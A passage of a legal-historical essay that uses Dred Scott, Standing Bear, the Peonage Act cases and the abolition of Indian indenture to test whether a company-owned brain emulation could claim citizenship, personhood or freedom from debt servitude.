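The second ruling also undermines the first, in which Taney told Black Americans to seek a change in their status through politics, because it denied Congress the power to keep slavery out of the territories. Anyone who wants judges to defer to legislatures about new claimants has to reject this half of the decision. Suppose Congress passed a law freeing emulations, and the company that owned them objected that the law destroyed its property. A court that sided with the company would be following Taney's second ruling, even if it claimed to be exercising judicial restraint.

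### The Civil Rights Act and the Fourteenth Amendment

No later court overruled *Dred Scott*. In 1862 President Lincoln's Attorney General, Edward Bates, advised that every person born in the country was, on the face of it, a citizen from birth, regardless of race. After the Civil War, Congress put that opinion into the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which made citizens of everyone born in the country who was not "subject to any foreign power", except "Indians not taxed".

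Opponents said Congress could not set aside a Supreme Court precedent by statute. The Act's supporters turned to the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868, partly to answer this objection and partly to stop a future Congress from repealing the rule. The amendment begins by making citizens of "all persons born or naturalized in the United States" who are subject to its jurisdiction.

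The U.S. Supreme Court retold this history in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), where a majority of five struck down an executive order denying citizenship to American-born children whose parents were in the country unlawfully or temporarily. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Taney acknowledged that Black Americans were born in the country and owed it allegiance. Those were the common-law tests of citizenship, but Taney replaced them with a test of ancestry. Roberts wrote that the Court had overruled the common law and that the people eventually overruled its decision.

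Four justices did not join that opinion, but the dispute was over how far the Fourteenth Amendment reaches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas agreed in his dissent that the Citizenship Clause had overruled *Dred Scott*. He read the clause as covering people domiciled in the United States, as Black Americans had been in 1857.

Supporters of the membership view can fairly say that the exclusion ended through the remedy Taney had named, a constitutional amendment. But the amendment came eleven years after the decision and only after a civil war, and the people harmed by the delay had no vote on their own exclusion.

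### Standing Bear and the word "person"

The Act of 1866 left out "Indians not taxed", and courts treated Native Americans born under tribal authority as members of separate nations. A Nebraska case tested what protection someone who was not an American citizen could still claim.

The federal government had moved the Ponca people from their reservation in Dakota to the Indian Territory, in what is now Oklahoma. Standing Bear, a Ponca leader, testified that 158 of the 581 who went there died within about a year. He left with some of the survivors, carrying his son's bones to bury at home. Soldiers under Brigadier General George Crook arrested the party on the Omaha reservation, where they had started farming, and prepared to send them back. Standing Bear and 25 others petitioned for habeas corpus in April 1879.

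The government's lawyer argued that only citizens could use the writ. According to the State of Montana, he also said that Standing Bear was not even a "person". Standing Bear addressed the court himself. He held up his hand and said that if he pricked it, he would feel pain and his blood would flow, the same colour as the judge's.

Judge Elmer Dundy freed the Poncas on 12 May. In *United States ex rel. Standing Bear v. Crook*, he wrote that his sympathy for them could not decide the case and turned to the wording of the habeas corpus statute, which allowed "persons" or "parties" to apply and did not require them to be citizens. Dundy looked up "person" in Webster's dictionary, which defined it as "a self-conscious being" and "a moral agent", but especially as a living human. He thought this was broad enough to include a Native American, and added that federal statutes counted even corporations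 as persons.

His other argument came from criminal law. Native Americans, at least when off their reservations, had to obey the criminal law and could be imprisoned for breaking it. Dundy reasoned that it would be unjust if they had no way to test whether an imprisonment was lawful. The government's lawyer objected that no Native American had ever used the writ in a federal court. Dundy called that a non sequitur, since courts keep a power even if nobody has asked them to use it.

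The government had to show legal authority for holding Standing Bear, and it could not. Dundy had "searched in vain for the semblance of any authority" to force the Poncas back to the Indian Territory. Mansfield had made a similar demand of Steuart. But Dundy first had to decide that Standing Bear could petition the court, a point nobody had disputed in *Somerset*.

The decision carries limited weight as precedent. Dundy was a trial judge, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning. When the government appealed, Justice Samuel Miller refused to hear the case because the Poncas had gone free and were not before him. But the legal commentary site Balls and Strikes notes that scholars still cite Dundy's ruling, alongside Supreme Court decisions about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, for the right of noncitizens to habeas corpus.

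### The membership view without race

A defender of the membership view can drop Taney's racial premise and keep his point about institutions. Every new holder of rights places duties on everyone else, who may have to pay for a lawyer, obey a court order or share political power. In a democracy, people should agree to those duties through representatives they can vote out, and judges appointed for life cannot agree on their behalf.

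Judges are also badly placed to work out the details. A court hearing the copy's case has only one copy and one company before it, so it cannot decide how many copies a host may make, who must pay to keep them running or whether they may vote. A legislature can hold hearings and grant some of these rights without the rest. It can also reverse its decision more easily than a court that has found a right in the Constitution.

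Writing for the Institute for Family Studies, a research group, John Ehrett (2026) argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* that both courts and legislators should refuse personhood to AI systems. He quotes the law professor Richard Cupp, who bases human personhood on belonging to "the human community", where the ability to accept legal duties is the norm. Because personhood depends on what is normal for the community, infants and severely disabled people count without passing an individual test of intelligence. New York courts used related reasoning when they refused habeas corpus to chimpanzees.

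Some supporters of this view have different politics. Move to Amend's *Statement on Personhood for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the Constitution guarantees rights "exclusively to human persons". This is wrong as a description of current law, because courts have long given constitutional rights to corporations. It makes more sense as a proposal for what the law should be.

Ehrett expects the companies that own the hardware to become the spokesmen for any AI "persons", because an AI system cannot exist outside its hardware. In the running example, the company that hosts the copy might one day welcome a ruling that the copy is a person, if the company could then speak for it. Judges who admitted AI systems to the community out of sympathy could end up giving their hosts more influence.

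Ehrett is writing about chatbots and similar systems, and some of his reasons don't apply well to an emulation. He doubts that an AI system could bear legal duties, but a faithful emulation would understand a duty as well as the volunteer did, even if a court might struggle to punish it. He also says that a chatbot is not a distinct individual, but a single emulation with one person's memories looks much more like a distinct individual, at least until the company runs a second copy.

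A more general weakness of the institutional argument is that the excluded group has no vote on its own admission, and some of those who can vote may profit from keeping it out. Waiting for the legislature is neutral only if the legislature has some reason to act. The copy could not vote, and could not even write to a newspaper unless its host allowed it.

Dundy's ruling raises a different difficulty. Congress had written "persons", and he declined to read it as "citizens", so he did not have to invent a right for Native Americans. A judge who narrows a general word to the cases lawmakers had in mind may be defying them as much as a judge who stretches it. The membership view is therefore strongest where the text names a closed group, and much weaker where it covers "any person". The company could still question whether a word that Congress used for human beings extends to a copy of one,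 since Dundy himself concluded that Congress meant "all mankind".

### Whether copying a citizen creates one

Suppose the copy sues for its release in federal court, relying on diversity jurisdiction. The volunteer was born in the United States and lived in Missouri, and the company is a citizen of New York. The company can file Sandford's plea almost unchanged, arguing that the plaintiff is not a citizen of Missouri.

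Fonseca-Klein (2008), a lawyer writing about artificial general intelligence, foresaw this obstacle. She noted that no court had ever applied the word "citizen" to a computer, and she thought the other main route into federal court, for claims arising under federal law, was also limited to persons and citizens. That reading is too narrow, because the statute she quotes covers "all civil actions" arising under the Constitution, laws or treaties, and does not specify who may bring them. A claim under the Thirteenth Amendment could use that route. The company would then have to argue that the copy is not a person and so cannot sue at all, which is a different plea from Sandford's.

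The Fourteenth Amendment separates citizenship from personhood. Its first sentence makes citizens of persons "born or naturalized" in the country. It then forbids a state to deprive "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process, or to deny "any person" within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws. A copy would have to be a person to benefit from any of these provisions, and to be a citizen it would also have to be born or naturalised. The "any person" clauses restrain states, not companies, so they would help a copy mainly if a state's courts or police enforced the company's control over it.

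The copy could argue that it *is* the volunteer, who was born in the United States and never gave up citizenship. This argument works best when the volunteer is dead and only one copy is running. If the volunteer survived the scan, or the company ran ten copies, several claimants would base their citizenship on the same birth, and each would claim the same passport and vote. *Dred Scott* doesn't help resolve this, because Taney and Curtis were arguing about people who each existed only once.

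The copy could instead claim to be the volunteer's child. The constitutional rule that replaced *Dred Scott* would not help it, because that rule grants citizenship by place of birth, regardless of parentage. Bates denied that citizenship was ever hereditary. Under his rule, a copy of an American would have no better claim than a copy of a Canadian started on the same server. Congress grants citizenship by statute to some children born abroad to American parents, but it has passed no such law for copies.

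The remaining possibility is that starting a copy on an American server counts as a birth. The copy would certainly be subject to the jurisdiction of the United States, which the U.S. Supreme Court takes to mean the country's power to govern those within its territory. The difficulty is the word "born", because in *Trump v. Barbara* the Court read the Citizenship Clause in the established legal sense of its words, and in 1868 nobody used "born" for switching on a machine.

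The consequences would also worry a judge. Curtis had to answer a similar objection in 1857, that if freed slaves could be citizens, any master could create a citizen by freeing one. He replied that the state controlled whether a master could free anyone and what status the freed person would have. A legislature today could not give the same answer. The Fourteenth Amendment put citizenship by birth beyond its reach, so if starting a copy were a birth, a company could create ten thousand citizens in an afternoon. Lawmakers could ban or limit the copying, but they could not withhold citizenship from the copies already made. (If their ages also ran from that afternoon, none could claim a constitutional right to vote for eighteen years.)

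A copy of a citizen is therefore probably not a citizen under present law. Congress might be able to change that without a constitutional amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Samuel Alito observed in his *Barbara* dissent that the Fourteenth Amendment settles who must be a citizen but leaves open who may become one by Act of Congress. Basing such a law on the naturalisation power could be difficult, because Curtis understood it as a power to remove the disabilities of foreign birth, and a copy started in Missouri is not foreign.

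In its dispute with the company, though, the copy may not need citizenship. Standing Bear won his freedom without it, and the Thirteenth Amendment does not mention citizens. State courts can also issue habeas corpus, which matters because the copy is held by a private company, whereas Standing Bear was held by an army officer. The copy would still have to persuade a judge that it was a person. It could argue, as Standing Bear did, that it feels pain, but it could not use his argument that his blood was the same colour as the judge's.

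## The view that the law should ban the practice, even by consent: the Peonage Act of 1867

The Peonage Act of 1867 banned compelled labour for debt throughout the United States, whether or not the worker had consented. Many of the workers whom Congress tried to free had agreed to their service, or at least to the debt behind it. Somerset and Standing Bear, by contrast, had signed nothing, so their captors could not cite a contract to justify holding them. If the Act covered the copy, the company could no longer use the volunteer's licence, its best answer to a habeas petition, to keep the copy at work.

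### Debt and captivity in New Mexico

When the United States took New Mexico from Mexico in the 1840s, it inherited a labour system that dated from Spanish rule. Kiser (2017), in *How New Mexico's "Peons" Became Enslaved to Debt*, describes poor people borrowing from landowners for food, shelter, or the high fees that Catholic priests charged for weddings, baptisms and funerals. Borrowers had to work for the lender until they cleared the debt, but lenders manipulated the interest so that they never could. Peons and masters were both Hispanic, Catholic citizens, and differed mainly in how much land and money they had.

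An 1851 territorial law let the authorities imprison a peon at the master's request for failing to do assigned work. It required local officials to chase runaways and protected masters from prosecution for abusing servants who refused to work or tried to escape. Legislators borrowed some of these provisions from slave codes.

New Mexicans had also held Native American captives since the early 1700s. In January 1867, Senator Charles Sumner brought the Senate a report that US Army personnel were helping to keep Mexicans and captured Native Americans in peonage (Soifer 2012, *Federal Protection, Paternalism, and the Virtually Forgotten Prohibition of Voluntary Peonage*).

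Accounts differ on how far peons had chosen their position. Kiser calls the servitude hereditary, because a master could make a dead peon's children work off the remaining debt. By contrast, in *Peonage Cases* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 1903), Judge Jones told a grand jury that a peon was a free man who entered the relation by choice and could vote, and that a peon's child did not become a peon. In the system's early days, a peon could also change masters by finding a new employer to pay off the debt. The two accounts are consistent if Jones was describing the territory's law and Kiser was describing what masters did. Jones himself said that magistrates often disregarded the rights of the poor, and that more and more people were becoming bound, for longer and longer.

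Peonage continued in New Mexico after the Thirteenth Amendment, which should have ended it in 1865. The courts there treated the Amendment as destroying the masters' rights and released peons who applied for habeas corpus, but the Amendment set no criminal penalty. Masters carried on as before, claiming that debt service was voluntary and so fell outside a ban on involuntary servitude. According to Jones, many of the released peons went back to masters who would feed and clothe their families. He thought the system had degraded them, though people with no land or money may have had no better way to eat.

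### What Congress voided and what it punished

*An Act to abolish and forever prohibit the System of Peonage*, passed by the U.S. Congress, makes it unlawful to hold "any person to service or labor under the system known as peonage", in New Mexico or anywhere else in the country. It voids every law, regulation or "usage" by which anyone might try to establish, maintain or enforce "the voluntary or involuntary service or labor of any persons as peons", whether in payment of a debt or obligation "or otherwise". Anyone who holds a person in peonage, or arrests or returns a person to it, faces a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, a prison term of one to five years, or both.

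A shorter section of the Act required everyone in military or civil service in New Mexico to help enforce the ban. A soldier who obstructed it faced a court martial and dishonourable dismissal, and could never again hold an office of trust under the government.

The word "voluntary" appears only in the clause about laws and usages, not in the clause that creates the crime. Congress plainly meant that no law could enforce a peon's service, even if the peon had agreed to it. It is less clear whether Congress also meant to stop people from willingly working off a debt when they could leave at any time.

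### Clyatt v. United States

Federal courts in the South were late to apply the Act. In 1905, Judge Swayne of northern Florida told a grand jury that the first peonage case he knew of in that part of the country had reached his court in about April 1901, thirty-four years after Congress passed the law.

The defendant in that case, Samuel Clyatt, travelled from Georgia to Florida and had two Black men, Will Gordon and Mose Ridley, arrested on Georgia warrants for larceny. The warrants were almost certainly an excuse. Clyatt wanted to take them back to Georgia by force to work off a debt to his firm. A jury convicted him of returning them to peonage, and the court sentenced him to four years' hard labour.

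In *Clyatt v. United States* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act. Justice Brewer, who wrote the *Hodges* opinion a year later, defined peonage as compulsory service based on the worker's debt to the master, and called the debt "the basal fact". He said that the terms "voluntary" and "involuntary" peonage described only how the service began, since some debtors agreed to serve their creditors and others were forced to by law. In either case, a debtor who could not leave without paying was in involuntary servitude.

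Brewer distinguished peonage from ordinary work in payment of a debt. A worker who has promised to pay in labour can break the promise at any time. The creditor may sue for damages, but "no law or force compels performance or a continuance of the service".

The Court upheld the law but reversed Clyatt's conviction and ordered a new trial, because the indictment accused him of *returning* the men to peonage and the prosecution had offered no evidence that they had been peons before. Justice John Harlan objected that the evidence showed "barbarities of the worst kind" and that the trial judge had been right to leave the case to the jury.

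### Bailey, Reynolds and the use of criminal law

Southern legislatures found a less direct way to keep indebted workers in place. Alabama made it a crime to take an advance on wages with intent to defraud the employer. Intent is hard to prove, so in 1903 the state made leaving the job without just cause and without repaying prima facie evidence of that intent, enough to convict if nothing contradicted it. Defendants could not easily contradict it, because Alabama's courts did not let them testify about intentions they had not told anyone.

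In December 1907 Alonzo Bailey took a $15 advance from the Riverside Company and agreed to work for a year as a farmhand. The company would pay him $12 a month, less $1.25 towards the debt. He left after about five weeks. A court fined him $30 plus costs, with 136 days' hard labour if he did not pay.

In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the presumption of fraud. Alabama could not have authorised the company to seize Bailey and hold him until he had worked off the $15, and Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that the threat of prison had the same effect. Bailey's signature made no difference, because the contract left him liable for any loss he caused by leaving, "but not to enforced labor". If consent were an exception to the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude, an employer could evade the ban by lending every worker a few dollars on the first day.

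Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, joined by Justice Horace Lurton. He argued that a suit for damages already pressures people to keep their promises, and that a fine only increases that pressure. If damages were lawful, he could not see how a fine turned a worker into a slave. He also thought labourers would get worse terms if their employers had no remedy for a broken contract.

Holmes was right that a lawsuit is a form of pressure, but an order to pay $15 takes little from a penniless farmhand, while a sentence of hard labour takes his work, which is what the employer wanted. Holmes's worry about terms is more serious, because someone who can offer a lender only future work will find it harder to borrow if the lender cannot compel that work. A volunteer who wants a scan but cannot afford one would be in that position.

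Three years later the Court dealt with a system in which the debts grew. Alabama allowed a private employer to pay a convict's fine and costs in return for labour. Ed Rivers, convicted of petty theft, owed $58.75 and agreed to work it off for J. A. Reynolds at $6 a month, which would take nearly ten months. Had he refused, he would have faced at most 68 days' hard labour. He stopped working after about a month. An Alabama court convicted him of breaking the contract and fined him one cent, but the costs came to about $87, and he signed on with another employer for more than fourteen months.

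In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), Justice William Day of the U.S. Supreme Court described such a convict as chained to "an ever-turning wheel of servitude". This time Holmes agreed with the result. He still saw nothing wrong in punishing someone for breaking a reasonable labour contract. But he wrote that people in trouble will accept anything that brings immediate relief, and that Alabama's laws inevitably led to a series of contracts, each longer than the last. He inferred that the state must have intended this result.

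### How long peonage lasted

Kiser writes that most peons in New Mexico were free by the 1870s. Peonage lasted far longer in the South. The federal government hesitated to bring new prosecutions while Clyatt's appeal was pending, and by 1905 Swayne had a backlog. He described employers who had a worker arrested, came to the jail a few hours later and offered to get the charges dropped if the worker returned. Others sent armed "woods riders" after runaways. In *United States v. McClellan*, Speer (1904) considered the indictment of a Georgia sheriff and a lawyer for seizing Black citizens and selling them into forced labour.

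*Peonage*, a pamphlet by Hershaw from the period, reports that some people denied that any of this was peonage. They argued that the word meant only the system of Mexico and Spanish America, and did not cover working for a creditor in the South, willingly or not. The Court rejected this argument in *Bailey*, where Hughes wrote that Congress had been concerned with a condition, "however named".

Florida shows how little a court ruling could achieve by itself. Its legislature copied Alabama's presumption of fraud in 1907 and dropped it in 1913, after *Bailey*. In 1919 the state supreme court struck down what was left of the law, and the legislature passed a new version that year with the presumption restored. It re-enacted the law in 1941 and again in 1943, a year after the US Supreme Court had struck down a similar law in Georgia.

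A man named Pollock faced a charge under that law in January 1943 over a $5 advance. He had no lawyer, and he pleaded guilty because he thought that leaving a job while in debt to the employer was itself the crime. The judge sentenced him to a $100 fine or sixty days in jail. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944) struck down the whole statute, because the presumption might frighten people into pleading guilty even when prosecutors did not have to use it. Jackson called the 1867 Act "a shield and a sword". Workers such as Bailey and Pollock used it as a defence against state prosecution, and federal prosecutors used it against employers such as Reynolds.

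Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama* says that many Southern states continued the practice for decades after 1911. None of these sources estimates how many workers were involved. Prosecutions are a poor measure, because they depended on officials willing to bring them and juries willing to convict. The sources establish that peonage was still going on more than seventy-five years after Congress prohibited it.

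### Coercion without force or law

All these employers relied on physical force or the criminal law. In 1983 Michigan officials removed two men, Robert Fulmer and Louis Molitoris, from a dairy farm whose owners, the Kozminski family, had also used other methods. Both men were in their sixties and had intellectual disabilities. They worked seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day, at first for $15 a week and later for nothing. Prosecutors called them "psychological hostages" of the Kozminskis, who had abused them, cut them off from relatives and visitors, and brought them back when they left.

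A jury convicted the Kozminskis under two criminal statutes on involuntary servitude, but in *United States v. Kozminski* (1988) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial judge had defined the offence too broadly. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that prosecutors had to show that the employer used or threatened physical restraint, physical injury or legal process. Psychological pressure alone was not enough, because a crime that depended on the victim's state of mind would not give ordinary people fair warning of what was illegal. The Court allowed a retrial because the record contained some evidence of force and threats.

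Congress responded in 2000 with the Victims of Trafficking and Violence Protection Act. According to a federal appeals court quoted by Soifer, Congress wanted to correct *Kozminski* and was concerned about traffickers who use "nonviolent coercion". The Act also raised the maximum sentence for holding someone in peonage to twenty years. Convictions have remained difficult to obtain, and Soifer cites two forced-labour prosecutions in Hawaii that the government dropped in 2011 and 2012.

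### Whether Congress banned willing service too

Soifer thinks lawyers have virtually forgotten the boldest part of the 1867 Act, which protected people even from service they had chosen. In this reading, the Thirteenth Amendment had already banned involuntary servitude, and Congress added the word "voluntary" to go further. The words "or otherwise" extended the ban beyond debt. Congress put the South under military rule on the same day, so it was not inclined to take a narrow view of its own powers.

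Soifer also suggests that members of Congress remembered enslaved people who had "chosen" slavery. In Betty's Case (1857), Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts spoke for ten minutes with a young woman who had been a slave in Tennessee. He let her go back because he thought stopping her would deny her freedom. Soifer observes that staying in a free state often meant abandoning a partner or children who were still enslaved. The case is a good reason to distrust consent, but Soifer only infers that it influenced Congress.

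*Clyatt* is difficult to reconcile with this theory. If "voluntary" refers only to how the service began, the Act bans only service that the Amendment had already banned, though it adds penalties. Events in New Mexico support Brewer's reading, since masters there had used the word "voluntary" for people they would not let go, and Congress had good reason to deprive them of that excuse. Soifer can reply that Congress voided laws that "establish" voluntary service as well as laws that "enforce" it. But the text covers only service "as peons", and the Supreme Court treats a peon as a debtor who cannot quit.

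Trieber (1905), a trial judge, came closer to Soifer's position. He told an Arkansas grand jury that a contract to work off a debt was void even if the labourer had signed it willingly and with full knowledge of its conditions. He compared it to a loan at an illegal rate of interest, which the law refuses to enforce because poor borrowers will agree to any terms. Yet he too defined peonage as holding a worker who wants to leave. He also said that a worker who left was liable for breach of contract, which seems inconsistent with the contract being void.

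Trieber also gave a political reason for the ban. He considered peonage more dangerous to a republic than slavery because peons, unlike slaves, could vote, so a rich employer with thousands of indebted workers might decide an election. The danger would be much greater if the law ever gave emulations the vote, because a company could create indebted voters by copying emulations.

Soifer is more persuasive about neglect. The ban remains in the US Code almost word for word, and it might have supported a civil suit for Fulmer and Molitoris's lost wages. Neither man seems to have owed the Kozminskis anything, so the suit would have depended on the words "or otherwise". Some federal courts have also required people suing under the Act to show that a state was involved in the abuse. Soifer calls that requirement doubtful, since it comes from case law on the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states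 ratified only after Congress passed the Act. *Clyatt* supports Soifer on this point, because Brewer held that the Act applied directly to private individuals.

### The Slaughter-House dictum

The Supreme Court had mentioned peonage long before *Clyatt*. In the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), New Orleans butchers argued unsuccessfully that a state-granted monopoly violated the Thirteenth Amendment, among other provisions. In the Court's opinion, which Soifer quotes, Justice Samuel Miller conceded that Congress had only the enslavement of Black Americans in mind when it proposed the Amendment, but wrote that the text forbids every other kind of slavery, "now or hereafter". He added that if Mexican peonage or the Chinese "coolie" system (a derogatory period word for Asian contract labour) developed into slavery on American soil, the Amendment "may safely be trusted to make it void".

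The remark was dictum, since the butchers were neither peons nor contract labourers. Miller said only that the Amendment would apply if either system became slavery, not that either already was. *Clyatt* later held that the Amendment does apply to peonage.

A lawyer for the copy would quote "now or hereafter" to answer the objection that nobody in 1865 had a scanned brain in mind. Nobody had been thinking of Chinese contract workers either, and Miller still thought the Amendment covered them. But his examples were new systems of bondage, and he described their possible victims as "the Mexican or Chinese race", so he was extending the Amendment from one group of human beings to others. The company could accept everything he wrote and still deny that the Amendment applied to software.

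### A copy that owes for its own scan

Suppose the company lends the volunteer the $100,000 price of the scan, and the licence makes the copy responsible for the loan. The company credits the copy with $4,000 a month for its work and charges it $4,500 a month for hardware, so its debt grows by $500 a month. After ten years the copy has earned $480,000 and owes $160,000, even if the company charges no interest.

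No court has considered such an arrangement, but it fits most of Brewer's definition, since there is a debt and the copy works for its creditor. In the habeas case, the effect of the licence depended on whether the copy was the volunteer or someone new. That hardly matters here, because the Act covers service that is, in Brewer's terms, either voluntary or involuntary in origin. The copy's service would be voluntary in origin if it is the volunteer, because it agreed to the debt, and involuntary if it is someone new, because the company imposed the debt on it.

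Peonage does not require a growing debt. Bailey won even though his debt was shrinking by $1.25 a month. The figures would still be useful evidence. Holmes changed his vote in *Reynolds* because Alabama's contracts were bound to grow longer, and a monthly charge that exceeds the monthly wage is bound to have the same effect. Proof that the hardware really costs $4,500 would rebut an accusation that the company padded the bill, but it would not entitle the company to compel the work.

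Compulsion depends on what the company does when the copy asks to stop. If the company only sues for the $160,000, *Clyatt* allows that. If another host offers to take the copy and the company refuses to release the files until someone pays, it is holding a worker for debt. Congress banned peonage even though New Mexico's peons could leave once someone paid their debts.

The company's most likely answer lies between these: it might say that the copy is free to stop working, but that the company will then stop paying for the servers. A human worker who loses a job and company housing in the same week is in serious trouble but still alive, whereas the copy would stop running, perhaps permanently. Under *Kozminski*, a court would have to decide whether a threat to switch off the copy is a threat of physical injury or merely a refusal to keep supplying electricity. Courts have less need to find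 physical force under the law of 2000, but *Kozminski* still governs the meaning of "involuntary servitude" in the older statutes.

Pope's *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor in the Constitutional Law* (2010) draws a general test from *Pollock*, which is that the law should protect whatever rights workers need to have the "power below" to resist harsh treatment. The right to quit gives most people some of that power because they can go to another employer. A copy would also need a right to transfer its files and a host willing to receive them.

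The word "persons", which the Thirteenth Amendment does not use, is still an obstacle to protecting emulated minds under the Act. The Act voids only the service of "any persons as peons" and punishes only those who hold "any person". The company could well be a person under the Act, as corporations usually are in federal statutes. But the victim has to be someone who can labour under compulsion, and a judge would probably read that as a human being. In a prosecution, the company would also benefit from lenity, the rule that courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused, which O'Connor applied in *Kozminski*.

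Unlike Somerset, the copy can reply that only a legal person can owe money, so a company that has billed it for ten years has been treating it as one. Judge Dundy reasoned similarly from Standing Bear's duty to obey the criminal law. But the company can avoid this argument by cancelling the debt and claiming the copy as property. The copy would then have to persuade a court that the Act's phrase "or otherwise" covers labour without a debt, or else rely on the Thirteenth Amendment and argue that it is a slave.

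## The view that politics, not doctrine, ends unfree labour: the abolition of indenture

The Peonage Act applied only in the United States. In Britain's sugar colonies, an Indian labourer who walked off a plantation in 1912 could still go to prison, and more than a million Indians went abroad under such contracts between 1834 and 1920. No court ruled the system unlawful. The Government of India stopped recruitment in March 1917, after Indian politicians had made indenture a question of national honour and the First World War had made ships scarce.

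The case against indenture barely changed between January 1838, when British abolitionists were calling it "a new slavery", and 1912, when Indian politicians said much the same. But the Indian politicians had a following that the government could not safely ignore. This difference is the best evidence for the view that politics, not legal doctrine, ends unfree labour.

### What the worker signed

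When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, sugar planters turned to India for workers. Emigrants called the contract *girmit*, from the English word "agreement". Kumar's *Coolies of the Empire* gives its usual terms as five years' work at a fixed wage, with housing and medical care. A worker could then pay for the voyage home, or stay another five years and travel free. By 1912 the West Indian colonies paid only part of the fare, though Fiji still paid all of it.

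The terms of indenture resembled those of an ordinary job abroad, except for the penalties. The Government of India's *Abstract of Proceedings of the Council of the Governor General of India* (1912) reports a debate in which both sides described these penalties. Workers had to live on the estate of an employer they had not chosen, and could be arrested without a warrant for leaving it without a pass. Courts could fine or imprison them for refusing work, for staying away, or even for "an impertinent word or gesture" to an overseer. The agreements they had signed in India did not mention prison. If the employer broke the contract, an official called the Protector of Immigrants could sue the employer or cancel the contract.

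Employers in British Guiana and Fiji still routinely relied on the threat of prison, which the US Supreme Court had ruled out in *Bailey* a year before this debate.

### Why regulation lasted so long

John Scoble, a British abolitionist who toured British Guiana between 1838 and 1840, published accounts of kidnapping near Calcutta and of plantation staff who flogged workers and rubbed salt pickle into their backs. Parliament debated the trade, and the authorities suspended it with a formal ban in 1839. Gopal Krishna Gokhale, who led the campaign against indenture in the Viceroy's legislative council, later dated the suspension to 1837, which is too early because the first Indian workers reached British Guiana in 1838.

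According to Gokhale, three of the four members of a committee in Calcutta opposed ever reviving the indenture system. The House of Commons, with only about 150 members present, sided with the fourth. Emigration resumed to Mauritius in 1842 and to British Guiana in 1844. Jamaica lost its supply of Indian workers three times between 1845 and 1878 but regained it each time.

The government answered abuses with new safeguards. By 1912 recruiters needed a licence, and a registering officer had to question each recruit out of the recruiter's hearing. Doctors travelled on the ships, and inspectors visited the estates. These rules probably saved lives, but they also let officials answer every complaint by admitting the abuse and promising that better supervision would cure it. Kumar finds that the abolitionists' pamphleteering had ended by the 1870s, when colonial officials in India had fully institutionalised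 the system.

The safeguards also depended on people with reasons not to use them. Gokhale took three examples from evidence given to an official inquiry:

- Commander Coombes, the Protector in Trinidad, was a planter himself. He told workers who said they could not do their tasks that they could work for nothing in jail instead.
- A Protector named Hill, in the Straits Settlements, pressed planters to obey the health rules. They had him removed early and paid him £2,500 for the rest of his term.
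- Bateson, a magistrate in Mauritius, called himself "merely a machine for sending people to prison". Workers who accused an employer could rarely prove it, because their witnesses worked for the same man.

That inquiry, the Sanderson Committee, had no Indian member. It sat for 71 days from 1909, heard 83 witnesses and recommended that indenture continue. Gokhale pointed out that the British government had asked the committee how to encourage emigration to the colonies, which assumed that emigration should continue.

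### Gokhale's resolution of 4 March 1912

Gokhale had already won a smaller victory. On 25 February 1910 he proposed that India stop sending indentured workers to Natal, in South Africa, and the government agreed. To do this it needed a new law, which it applied to Natal from 1 July 1911. Coolitude's *The Abolition of Indentured Labour Migration*, a page from a University of Edinburgh project, instead dates the end of that migration to 1910.

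Two years later he asked the council to end indenture everywhere. He had five objections. The contract was unfair, because illiterate people signed it without knowing the penalties. The safeguards were illusory. The system had caused great suffering, including many deaths and suicides. It produced what he called "frightful immorality", because the rules required only 40 women for every 100 men and recruiters filled even that quota by dubious means. Finally, it degraded India in the eyes of the world.

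The government's own spokesman, a Mr Clark, gave the most damaging numbers. In British Guiana in 1907–08, employers brought about 3,800 complaints against an indentured population of 9,784, or 39 complaints and about 21 convictions for every hundred workers. In Fiji, more than nine in ten charges ended in conviction. Clark called the figures disquieting and hoped the colonies would hold an inquiry.

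Natal was Gokhale's clearest example of how a five-year indenture could last much longer. The colony charged former indentured workers £3 a year each if they stayed on as free people, and charged the same for each daughter aged 13 or over. A couple with two daughters of that age owed £12 a year out of a likely income of £24. They could avoid the tax by signing another indenture or leaving the colony.

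Clark had a serious defence. Indentured workers died at lower rates than people in the United Provinces, where many of them came from. This comparison makes the plantations look safer than they were, because doctors rejected unfit recruits and a province's death rate includes infants and the old. Clark's argument about poverty was stronger. His ally Fremantle, who had served on the Sanderson Committee, quoted a district gazetteer that put a farm labourer's pay at two and a half rupees a month, while indentured workers averaged about twelve. Some men in those districts pledged themselves for life to a landlord in return for a small loan. Clark said, "There is no bondage so pitiless as the bondage of poverty", and he refused to take away a means of escaping it.

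Gokhale's side compared the same twelve rupees with the wages of Bombay mill hands, many of whom earned more. Gokhale also calculated that the average returning emigrant had saved 150 rupees in five years, or two and a half a month. Neither comparison shows what a particular recruit gave up by leaving, which depended on whether that recruit could have found mill work.

The two men were closest on the penalties. Gokhale said he would withdraw most of his objection if the government removed criminal liability. He did not expect it to, because he thought the system could not work without the threat of prison. Clark admitted that the agreements left out the penalties and promised to look into it, but said most recruits knew what would happen if they broke the agreement.

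The council rejected the resolution by 33 votes to 22. All the supporters were Indian, and nearly all the opponents were British. Gokhale said he would keep bringing it back until it passed.

### How indenture became a question of national honour

Indian politicians ignored indenture for most of its history. Kumar (2014), in *Indian Nationalists and the End of Indentured Emigration*, traces their interest to the grievances of free Indian merchants in South Africa. White colonists there called every Indian a "coolie", whether shopkeeper, clerk or schoolmaster, and the merchants blamed indentured labourers for lowering their standing. In 1894 Natal's assembly passed a bill to take the vote from Indians, and Mohandas Gandhi, then working there for Gujarati businessmen, organised a petition against it.

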